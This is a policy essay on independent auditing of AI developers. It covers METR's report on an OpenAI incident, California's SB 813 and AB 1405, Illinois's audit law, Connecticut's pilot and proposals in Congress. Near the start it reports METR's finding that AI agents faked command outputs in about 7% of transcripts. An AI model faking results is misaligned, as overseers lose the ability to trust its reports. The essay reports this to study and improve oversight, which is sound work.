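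METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. The incentive is the same as in the example of the two verifiers, except that METR stood to lose access instead of fees.

METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more. The report also contains embarrassing findings, including that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. A company that wanted a whitewash would hardly have approved it. These are convincing reasons to trust METR on the questions it could ask, but they don't address the questions OpenAI excluded.

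According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony and could bring in outside groups like METR. METR could then criticise a developer without worrying about whether the developer would invite it back.

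### Changing who pays and who chooses

Governments could adapt the Gujarat system to AI. Developers would pay a levy into a public fund, and a government agency would choose each developer's verifier and pay it a fixed fee. The law could also require developers to give the verifier access and computing power, so that it wouldn't depend on their goodwill for either.

Governments have been reluctant to restrict how firms choose their verifiers. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left the requirement out of its 2002 reform. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no existing market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

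Random assignment would also be awkward with so few AI verifiers. If only three groups can evaluate a frontier model and one has a conflict of interest, only two remain to choose from. A verifier may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work like this, such as several years with the same client. An agency could still choose the verifier, so that a developer could not dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

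Insurers could pay the verifiers instead. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate report, since a lenient one could cost it money. Fortune's commentary predicts that outside verification will make such insurance possible. But insurers limit how much they will pay for any one event, so they have little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs ten times that limit or a thousand times.

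If verifiers needed a license, they would risk losing it for poor audits. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives would require security audits of the most powerful models by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits (Reuters, 2026). The threat of losing accreditation is weak unless someone repeats some of the audits, because the department would otherwise rarely learn that an audit was careless. Public institutes that already test frontier models could repeat these audits, provided they didn't compete with the auditors for clients.

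Professional standards are the least controversial proposal. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance or related standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about who should certify these skills. Groves and colleagues recommend separate qualifications for different specialities and shared ethical norms. Researchers have also begun to develop common methods. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template, and tried them on a program that labels business documents and another that helps allocate housing. Neither program resembles a frontier model, but a shared template would at least make it easier to see what an assessor had left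 out.

Training and common methods would help honest verifiers do better work and make careless work easier to spot. But they are unlikely to be enough while developers choose and pay their verifiers. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees, valid certificates and a standard report format, and they still falsified 29% of their readings.

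## What did California propose, and what did it enact?

As written in March 2025, California's SB 813 would have let an AI company use a private verifier's certificate to defeat almost any lawsuit over an injury its system caused. Under the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed about eighteen months later, an outside audit is only one piece of evidence in such a case. The legislature also removed a public commission and every requirement to say how much risk is acceptable, according to the successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site.

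### Eighteen months of amendments

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed private AI regulators, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, and McNerney replaced the whole text with the MRO plan in March.

California's Attorney General would have designated MROs for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing AI systems and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes control. An MRO would set its own requirements, certify systems that met them and decertify those that no longer did. The Attorney General could revoke a designation if the MRO systematically ignored its plan or a certified system caused significant harm.

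The Attorney General would have had little control between those two decisions, because the bill prohibited changing an MRO's plan and had each MRO audit its own independence from the industry. The Attorney General would also have had to designate at least one MRO, even if no applicant was good enough.

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become MROs. Some opponents wondered whether any other organisation in the country could qualify. A sponsor that hopes to be designated under its own bill has a reason to prefer light supervision, though it might also want to take part because it believes in private regulation.

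McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection and to have the Attorney General write minimum requirements for MROs' plans and rules on conflicts of interest. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0, but it stalled in the Appropriations Committee in May 2025.

The January 2026 version created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the private bodies, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Commissioners couldn't work for AI developers or own shares in AI companies, and could lose their seats only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. This version gave certified companies no legal protection. The Senate passed it 31 to 7.

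In June McNerney gave the commission the much bigger job of writing the standards itself. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether a system met California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded that minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standards. McNerney also dropped the ban on industry ties, and the commission would now have seven members, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI.

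Analysts for the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to create ongoing costs, probably totaling tens of millions of dollars, at an agency that had opened only five weeks earlier. California's Department of Technology also warned that the commission's work would overlap with SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission from the bill and gave a smaller set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Cost is a likely reason, though the official analyses contain no explanation. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 and the Senate passed it 37 to 0.

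| Version | Who recognises verifiers? | Who writes the standards? | How safe must a system be? | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Private MROs | "Acceptable" risk, undefined | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Private MROs | "Acceptable" risk, undefined | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
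| January 2026 | Commission | Private IVOs | Each IVO proposes a target | None specified |
| June 2026 | An agency, using the commission's criteria | Commission | "Demonstrable outcomes" | None specified until July, then relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody is required to; verifiers propose their own methods | No level stated | Relevant but not conclusive |

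### What the enacted law says

By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements for IVOs and criteria for judging applicants. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. This keeps one feature of a regulatory market, since the applicant designs the tests and the government decides whether the applicant is good enough. Unlike the 2025 bill, the law doesn't specify when a designation expires.

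The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also consider existing standards from governments, auditors, AI companies and standards bodies.

The ban on fees that depend on the result was added late. The text of 24 August would instead have barred any "financial" dependence on the company being assessed, which might have excluded every verifier that a developer pays. Two days later, McNerney removed the word "financial", allowed IVOs to charge reasonable market rates and added the ban. These changes make the scheme workable without public money. They also allow a verifier to earn most of its income from one developer without breaking the specific rule on payment, although the agency must consider whether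 such a relationship affects the verifier's judgement.

The agency must write suspension and termination procedures that consider six problems: failure to follow appropriate standards, serious misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The January version would also have allowed the commission to revoke a designation because a verified system had caused material harm, or because new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. Without those provisions, the agency could perhaps still treat either as evidence of incompetence, but it would have to justify doing so.

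Starting at least a year after its designation, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its standards and methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It may redact trade secrets and other sensitive information if it explains why.

The law doesn't require these reports to include any results. The January version would have required each IVO to report the combined results of all its assessments and whether companies had made the changes it prescribed. Losing that requirement is serious, because a lenient verifier and a strict one could describe identical methods. To tell them apart, legislators would need to know how many systems each verifier failed and, ideally, what happened to those systems afterwards.

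The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report the groups' findings to the legislature. Competitors may be good at noticing when a proposed standard favours one company, but they could also agree on a standard that is easy for all of them to meet.

Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria doesn't mean California endorses any AI system.

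The law is less clear about what an IVO will do. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI audit as a check of internal controls. But an IVO is supposed to be an expert in assessing the risks of AI systems, and another clause lets it register without auditing compliance with California law. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, wrote that auditors would check a company's controls, while IVOs would have the expertise to test the models themselves. The agency could adopt this sensible division of labour in its criteria, but the law doesn't state it so plainly.

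The agency can therefore choose IVOs, require reports from them and withdraw their designations. SB 813 does not expressly let it repeat an IVO's tests or make an IVO change a weak method. The agency could threaten to withdraw the designation, but that may be too severe a response to one bad test.

### Did any safety target survive?

The enacted law contains no target level of safety and doesn't tell anyone to set one. The January version came closest. For each risk that an applicant intended to verify, it had to propose:

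- a definition of an acceptable level of risk
- metrics that could show whether that level led to good outcomes
- target levels for those metrics, with the data behind them and the method of measurement
- a procedure for checking whether verified systems kept meeting the targets.

An applicant that wanted to verify companion chatbots might have proposed a limit on how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, such as one in a million conversations. It would have had to explain why it chose that limit and how it would keep counting failures after release. The commission could have rejected the applicant if the limit was too lax.

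This had two weaknesses. A private body would have proposed how much danger the public should accept, and the commission could only have accepted or rejected its plan. Two IVOs could also have set different targets for the same risk, which would have let companies choose the easier one. Still, a public body would have had to decide whether a numerical target was good enough.

The June version gave the decision to the commission, which was the right place for it if private bodies weren't to make political choices. The bill didn't specify what "demonstrable outcomes" were, and the commission would have had to work out what level of risk was "appropriate" given a system's purpose and the people it affected. After an amendment in July, the commission's criteria also had to be "objective and clearly defined". The commission might well have produced numerical targets, but McNerney removed it from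 the bill before it was set up.

As late as 24 August, the text defined an audit as a check of whether a system met California law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Two days later, the definition covered only internal controls.

An IVO must still identify metrics for assessing risk, but without targets it can't use them to determine whether a system is safe enough. For example, an IVO might find that a chatbot encourages self-harm once in every 100,000 conversations, but nobody has decided under SB 813 whether that is too often.

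### One lawsuit under each version

Suppose a taxi company buys a self-driving program that a private verifier has certified. The company's staff notice that the program often misses pedestrians at dusk, but the taxis stay on the road and one of them kills a woman crossing the street. Her family sues the taxi company and the program's developer. (This is adapted from an example in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.)

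Under the March 2025 version, both companies could have used the certificate as a complete defence. The family would have lost unless it could prove intentional misconduct, and ignoring a known fault might not have counted. Even Ball's plan for private governance is much less generous to developers, who lose their protection if they are reckless.

The certificate needed to be valid only at the time of the accident. A coalition of consumer and technology policy groups pointed out that the defence would still apply if the Attorney General had already begun to remove the verifier's designation or the verifier had begun to decertify the product.

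Under the May 2025 version, the taxi company would have had no special protection. The court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, but the family could have overcome this rebuttable presumption with evidence such as emails in which the developer's engineers discussed the problem at dusk. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed little. It also might not have helped against a claim that the program was a defective product, because such claims can succeed without proof of carelessness.

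The January 2026 version had no liability clause, so the certificate would have been ordinary evidence.

Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can tell the jury that an outside auditor approved its safety procedures, and the family can reply that the auditor never checked how the cars behaved at dusk. Failing to comply with a standard does not by itself make either company liable.

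The clause applies to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer has to publish any safety standards. It must publish criteria for verifiers and ask working groups to help identify standards. The phrase made more sense when a commission was going to publish an official list. A judge may now have to decide whether a standard counts as identified because a working group discussed it favourably.

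### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

The 2025 bill justified legal protection on the grounds that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and reward companies for following high standards. In a voluntary scheme, a company with a dangerous product has little other reason to invite an inspector. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that legal clarity would help people adopt AI.

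The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, replied that a company that follows a good private standard can already tell a court that doing so shows it took reasonable care. The group also argued that injured people shouldn't lose their case because of a bad standard.

A full defence therefore changes the verdict only when a court would have found the company liable even after seeing the certificate. It would prevent some mistaken verdicts and spare companies the expense of trials they would have won. But the legislature had no evidence that an MRO's certificate would be more reliable than a court's judgement, since no MRO had ever certified anything.

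The Senate Judiciary Committee was also worried about incentives. Under the full defence, the taxi company would have had a reason not to investigate its cars, because knowing about a fault might later help to prove intent. Developers would have had little reason to do more than the certificate required. MROs might have lowered their standards to compete for clients, and the evidence on paid verifiers supports this concern. The worst penalty an MRO faced under the bill was losing its designation.

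Removing the protection solved these problems but gave companies less reason to join. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the January version lacked "clear incentives", according to the Senate's floor analysis. Fathom expected verified companies to gain an advantage over competitors. This is plausible for a company that sells to hospitals or banks, which may ask for proof of safety, but less plausible for one that offers a free chatbot, whose users will probably never hear of an IVO.

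The legislature was right to reject the full defence, at least for now. If IVOs later show that the systems they approve cause fewer injuries, California could offer a limited presumption to companies that use them. But it would need results that IVOs don't have to report.

### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". AB 1405 regulates auditors when another law, such as SB 1119 on children's chatbots, creates work for them.

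The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. An auditor must list the laws it audits under, describe its procedures and explain any claims it makes about their accuracy.

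Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, because the law requires no examination and the agency must state that it isn't endorsing anyone on the list. Under the two laws, auditors must register but can choose whether to seek designation as an IVO, which is meant to show expertise.

The most useful part of AB 1405 may be its requirements for audit reports. An auditor must describe what it examined, what it found and, where appropriate, how the company could fix each deficiency. It must also disclose important gaps in its evidence or access. Under such a rule, if OpenAI or Anthropic withheld important records from an auditor, the auditor would have to say so. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

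The rules on independence are more detailed than those in SB 813. Auditors can't check their own work or have an outside interest that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't assign an employee to audit a subject that the employee was responsible for at the same company within the past year. Employees can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version, which would have created an enrolment scheme for AI auditors in 2027. The scheme would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the audited company. The enacted ban on taking such a job ends with the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer has a reason to please the company. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

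Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate and obtain the information it needs. It may remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. This partly makes up for the weak powers in SB 813, because an IVO that carries out these audits will have to register too. But the agency can investigate only after a complaint, and an audited company is unlikely to report its auditor for being too lenient.

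### Which objections did the final text answer?

Supporters thought California needed to settle who was qualified to test AI before it could rely on tests. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that there were no consistent requirements for safety testing and no reliable standards for testers. As evidence, the Assembly's privacy committee noted that the legislature had removed requirements for independent audits from drafts of SB 53 and several other AI bills.

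In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed credentials, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. SB 813 and AB 1405 try to create much the same things. The groups preferred national or international arrangements, so they could oppose the bills without contradicting themselves, but they couldn't also expect California to wait indefinitely for qualified auditors to appear.

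The Chamber's stronger objection was that seven commissioners couldn't understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field well enough to write standards for all of them, while established standards bodies can call on thousands of specialists. The final text answers this objection by having the agency judge applicants instead of writing standards. Working groups can supply some of the expertise, but the agency will still need people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one, and the law doesn't specify where it will find them.

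The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding, and whether the commission would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment before an agency adopts regulations. AB 1405 requires regulations under it to follow that act. SB 813 doesn't mention the act, though it would probably apply to any general rules the agency makes for IVOs. Removing the commission's standards made the question less important, but under the courtroom clause, an "identified" standard could still influence a lawsuit without public comment.

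TechNet had warned that other US states were developing their own versions of IVOs, which could leave companies with conflicting requirements. As a compromise, the legislature required the agency in the final text to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar purposes elsewhere. This should reduce duplicated work, but California will still have its own designation, criteria and registry.

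TechNet complained in 2025 that MROs would exclude industry. Company engineers now have a guaranteed place in the working groups, which addresses that complaint more fully. The consumer groups that opposed legal immunity got almost everything they asked for on that issue.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed the bill on the day it passed. It thought a California scheme was premature and lacked adequate safeguards to ensure IVOs were competent. It also feared that the courtroom clause would make voluntary audits a practical necessity, since a company without one might look careless to a jury. The first two complaints are reasonable, because the legislature left most of the safeguards for the agency to write. The third is a real possibility, but that pressure may be the strongest incentive to hire a verifier that remains in the law.

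Some supporters' arguments no longer apply to the law either. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised the June version because California would set the desired outcomes and independent experts would verify them. Fathom had also called its approach "outcome-based". Both wrote about earlier versions, and Fathom still supported the final one. Anthropic called the final bill a "simple but important step" but said more work was needed to require guardrails and have independent experts evaluate them. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the power to block the release of unsafe ones.

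## What have other US states and Congress done?

Illinois is the first US state to make the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Connecticut will try out government-approved verifiers that developers can choose to use. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed national rules, partly to stop states from each writing their own, but neither of their two plans had become law by early December 2026.

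### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois law differs most from the other two in its audit provision.

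The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only some kinds of incident count, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

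This definition specifies which harms count but not how unlikely they must be. The developer decides when a model's abilities become dangerous and which safeguards to use at that point, so this is a management-based rule. Each year, an auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rule.

A developer could pass with a weak framework if it describes its approach accurately and follows it. The law requires it to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including protecting unreleased models from theft and managing models that it uses only internally. The auditor must explain any material deviations and may recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance, but these recommendations don't cover how much risk it accepts.

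Illinois has less control over its auditors than California does. It doesn't license or register them. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body is responsible for inspecting auditors' work.

Even if one did, a back-check could be difficult. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but it can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict taking notes or keeping copies. Although these are sensible precautions against leaks, they could leave the auditor with few working papers for anyone else to examine.

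Officials may not see the whole report either. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too, for example to protect trade secrets. Another clause keeps unredacted reports held by officials out of public records, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provisions don't clearly entitle them to. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, which the attorney general could perhaps demand during an investigation.

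Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour. Bad publicity from a critical audit may therefore deter developers more than the fine, which makes the redactions more important.

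The reporting duties are more promising. Developers must tell Illinois about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send Illinois summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves, but Illinois will at least learn about some models that the public can't test.

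### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut requires safety targets similar to those California proposed in the January 2026 version of SB 813 and later dropped. To join Connecticut's pilot, a private body must propose an acceptable level of risk for each harm it wants to verify, along with metrics and targets.

The Connecticut General Assembly enacted the pilot twice in 2026. Section 33 of its *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) created the pilot. Section 67 of its *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) then repealed that section, and section 47 of the same act replaced it. In an analysis, staff of the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) called the two versions "substantially similar". Under the new version, the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers. The new section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

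In Connecticut's pilot, applicants propose the safety outcomes and the department decides whom to approve. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* instead says that the state sets the outcomes and independent experts verify them. Under section 33, the department would also have signed an agreement with each verifier that set minimum standards for its audits. This would have let officials negotiate over a weak plan, whereas California's commission could only have accepted or rejected one.

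Section 33 offered a modest legal benefit to developers who volunteered. A developer sued for an injury or property damage could use its certificate as evidence if the certificate covered that kind of harm. The certificate was inadmissible in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, so a private verifier's approval couldn't obstruct the government. Developers weren't supposed to benefit if they had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction it required. A developer that knew its self-driving taxis failed to detect pedestrians at dusk and did nothing would probably have fallen into this group.

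That exception was clumsily drafted. It said the whole evidence rule didn't apply to such developers, including the ban on using a certificate against the state. Read literally, it might have left a reckless developer freer to use its certificate than a careful one, which legislators presumably didn't want.

Section 33 also let the department end a verifier's participation if a model it had verified caused the type of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm exposed a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. California removed a similar provision from SB 813.

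A policy institute at the University of Connecticut must evaluate the pilot. Section 33 suggested that it consider whether the programme met its targets, how many companies took part and how the pilot affected innovation. This could produce the first real evidence about IVOs, but comparisons will be hard because companies that volunteer may already be safer than average, and five verifiers could set five different targets for different harms. Section 33 provided no dedicated funding, since the department had to run the pilot "within available appropriations". A few back-checks, like those in Gujarat, would make the evaluation much more informative.

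Virginia's April 2026 law orders a formal study of independent verification but doesn't create any verifiers, though some reports suggested the state had done more. Ohio's HB 628 also proposes independent verifiers, but it isn't among the laws that Fathom lists. The state's two-year legislative session ends on 31 December 2026, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse.

### Two plans in Congress

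Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs to continually check frontier models for catastrophic risks.

According to Fathom, CAISI would set the safety outcomes, and the IVOs would test the models directly rather than only confirm that developers had followed their own policies. An IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in. The attorneys general could then ask a court to penalize the developer or order it to stop.

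This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market than anything a US state has enacted, because a government would set the outcome and license the bodies that check it. The main difference is that the IVOs couldn't punish anyone. Leaving punishment to prosecutors and courts protects developers from a mistaken or biased verifier, but it takes time, and a court order would be useless if it came a week after a developer had published a dangerous model for anyone to copy.

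Seven weeks later, Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan as a cosponsor. The stand-alone bill is drawn from the larger draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The sponsors' summary lists model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, as reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

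Those duties are mostly to write things down, have them checked and report problems. They resemble Illinois's law more than the June draft's plan for licensed testers, and none sets a target for how safe a model must be. An "independent audit" can range from reading a company's files to spending weeks attacking its model, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on what auditors had to do.

| | Who sets the goal? | Who checks? | Compulsory? | What follows a failure? |
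|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The law names the harms; developers choose the thresholds | An auditor the developer hires | Yes, for the largest frontier developers | A published report, and possibly a fine of up to $3 million |
| Connecticut, pilot | Verifiers propose targets; a department approves verifiers | Up to five approved verifiers | No | The developer can lose its certificate |
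| Virginia, study | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft | CAISI | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Yes, for frontier models | Attorneys general can seek a penalty or a court order |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | National standards | Independent auditors | Yes, with duties that depend on size | The developer must report serious incidents |

Congress can't vote on a discussion draft until a member introduces it as a bill. The FRONTIER Act has been introduced, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. If it lapses, supporters would have to introduce it again.

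### Should federal law override the states?

The June draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws offered states less in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating federal safety rules to replace them. Republican lawmakers tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

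There is a good case for national rules. A developer usually releases the same model throughout the country, so fifty audits would waste the time of the few people qualified to do them. A single federal licence would also stop developers from looking for the state with the laxest verifiers. Illinois's legislators evidently value uniformity, since SB 315 bars the state's cities and counties from regulating AI.

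State laws differ less on frontier AI than on AI in general, because California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions and requirements. A federal override could remove working rules before their replacements were ready. For example, a three-year override that began in January 2027 and covered SB 315 would cancel Illinois's audits for 2028 and 2029. If CAISI took two years to write its standards and license the first IVOs, nobody would have to audit a frontier developer for most of the three years.

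Illinois has an alternative to a federal override of state law. Its emergency management agency must identify federal rules that are substantially equivalent to SB 315 or stricter, including on incident reports and independent audits. A developer can choose to follow those rules instead, so one audit could satisfy both governments. Breaking the federal rules would also break Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could still act when federal officials won't.

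Developers might reasonably prefer an override, because states could disagree about which federal rules were equivalent. Congress could address that concern by overriding a state's audit requirement only after licensed federal verifiers had started work. Governor Pritzker doubts that Congress will produce rules worth waiting for. Before signing SB 315, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (quoted in the Daily Herald).

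### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Fathom want

Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for outside checks around the time of the June draft, and Fathom compared them in its essay on the draft. Fathom judged OpenAI's plan the weakest. That judgement is not neutral, because Fathom has campaigned for IVOs for years and once presented itself as a possible private regulator, but the differences it identifies are still important.

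| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the verifier? | Verifiers need a licence | No government licence; developers hire their own auditors | Government |
| What does government set? | The safety outcome | Only the audit method | The safety outcome |
| Can a bad result block a release? | Yes, government should be able to block or deter it | No, government can only advise | Some mechanism should, but its form is undecided |

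OpenAI's plan would let developers choose their auditors, as Illinois's law does. The trial in Gujarat suggests that this is a mistake. Anthropic proposes pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against developers choosing a lenient one. These proposals resemble two of the changes that worked in Gujarat.

The disagreement over what government should set is harder to resolve. Suppose CAISI set only the testing method, and an auditor found that a model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. Everyone could trust the figure, but the developer would still decide whether six was too many. Fathom and Anthropic want CAISI to decide instead, which would be more democratic. OpenAI's approach is easier to start now, because nobody has enough evidence to set a credible limit for some of the worst risks, including biological weapons. CAISI could begin with methods,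 provided the law gave it a deadline for setting limits where the evidence allowed.

The power to block a release matters most when the harm would be irreversible. A fine can't undo a pandemic, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so advice alone is too weak for catastrophic risks. But a government that could block any release might use this power against a company whose politics it disliked. Requiring officials to persuade a judge, as the June draft would, reduces that danger. A short automatic delay while the judge considered the evidence would keep a court order from coming too late.

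Fathom wants checks to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. It admits that competition between verifiers suits the voluntary checks better. Competition was supposed to make private regulators more inventive than public ones. If it doesn't work well for frontier models, there is less reason to prefer several private verifiers to one public institute for the risks that worry Fathom most.

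Fathom says all this shows a convergence on independent verification, and that Google DeepMind is part of it. Its evidence for including DeepMind is a podcast in which Owen Larter, the company's head of frontier policy, called for "a fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach to governance". A company could support that approach without accepting a licensed verifier.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

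Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision.

The point about records applies to Illinois too. If a manager overrules a safety engineer's objection to a release and nobody writes this down, an auditor eight months later will find only a signed approval. A law could require developers to record, before each release, any failed tests, objections and reasons for overruling them. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model, though staff might become more careful about what they put in writing.

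Other critics think the laws require too much too soon. NetChoice opposed SB 315 because safety audits of frontier models have no recognised standards. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which is more sympathetic to outside assessment, adds that experts don't agree on the key risks and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. An audit could therefore be expensive and still miss the most important risks.

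The cost of audits is unlikely to overwhelm small companies in Illinois, because developers with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt. But the exemption could also cover a new company that raised billions from investors and built one of the world's most capable models before it had many customers. That company would have to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover such a company without burdening ordinary start-ups.

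The lack of standards is a more serious problem. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't make anyone responsible for developing standards that suit frontier AI. If nobody develops them before 2028, the first auditors will have to adapt methods from other fields or invent their own, and developers will be able to hire the auditor whose methods they like best.

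## How does the European Union control the standards its AI law relies on?

Illinois requires audits to follow accepted standards but doesn't ask anyone to write them. The European Union asked two private bodies to write standards for its AI Act, and had to postpone a large part of the law when those standards were late.

### From a law to a presumption

Since 1985, many EU product safety laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to private standard-setters. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or help doctors make a diagnosis. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the act doesn't specify the level.

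The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft. The public can comment on it, and the national bodies vote on the final text. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

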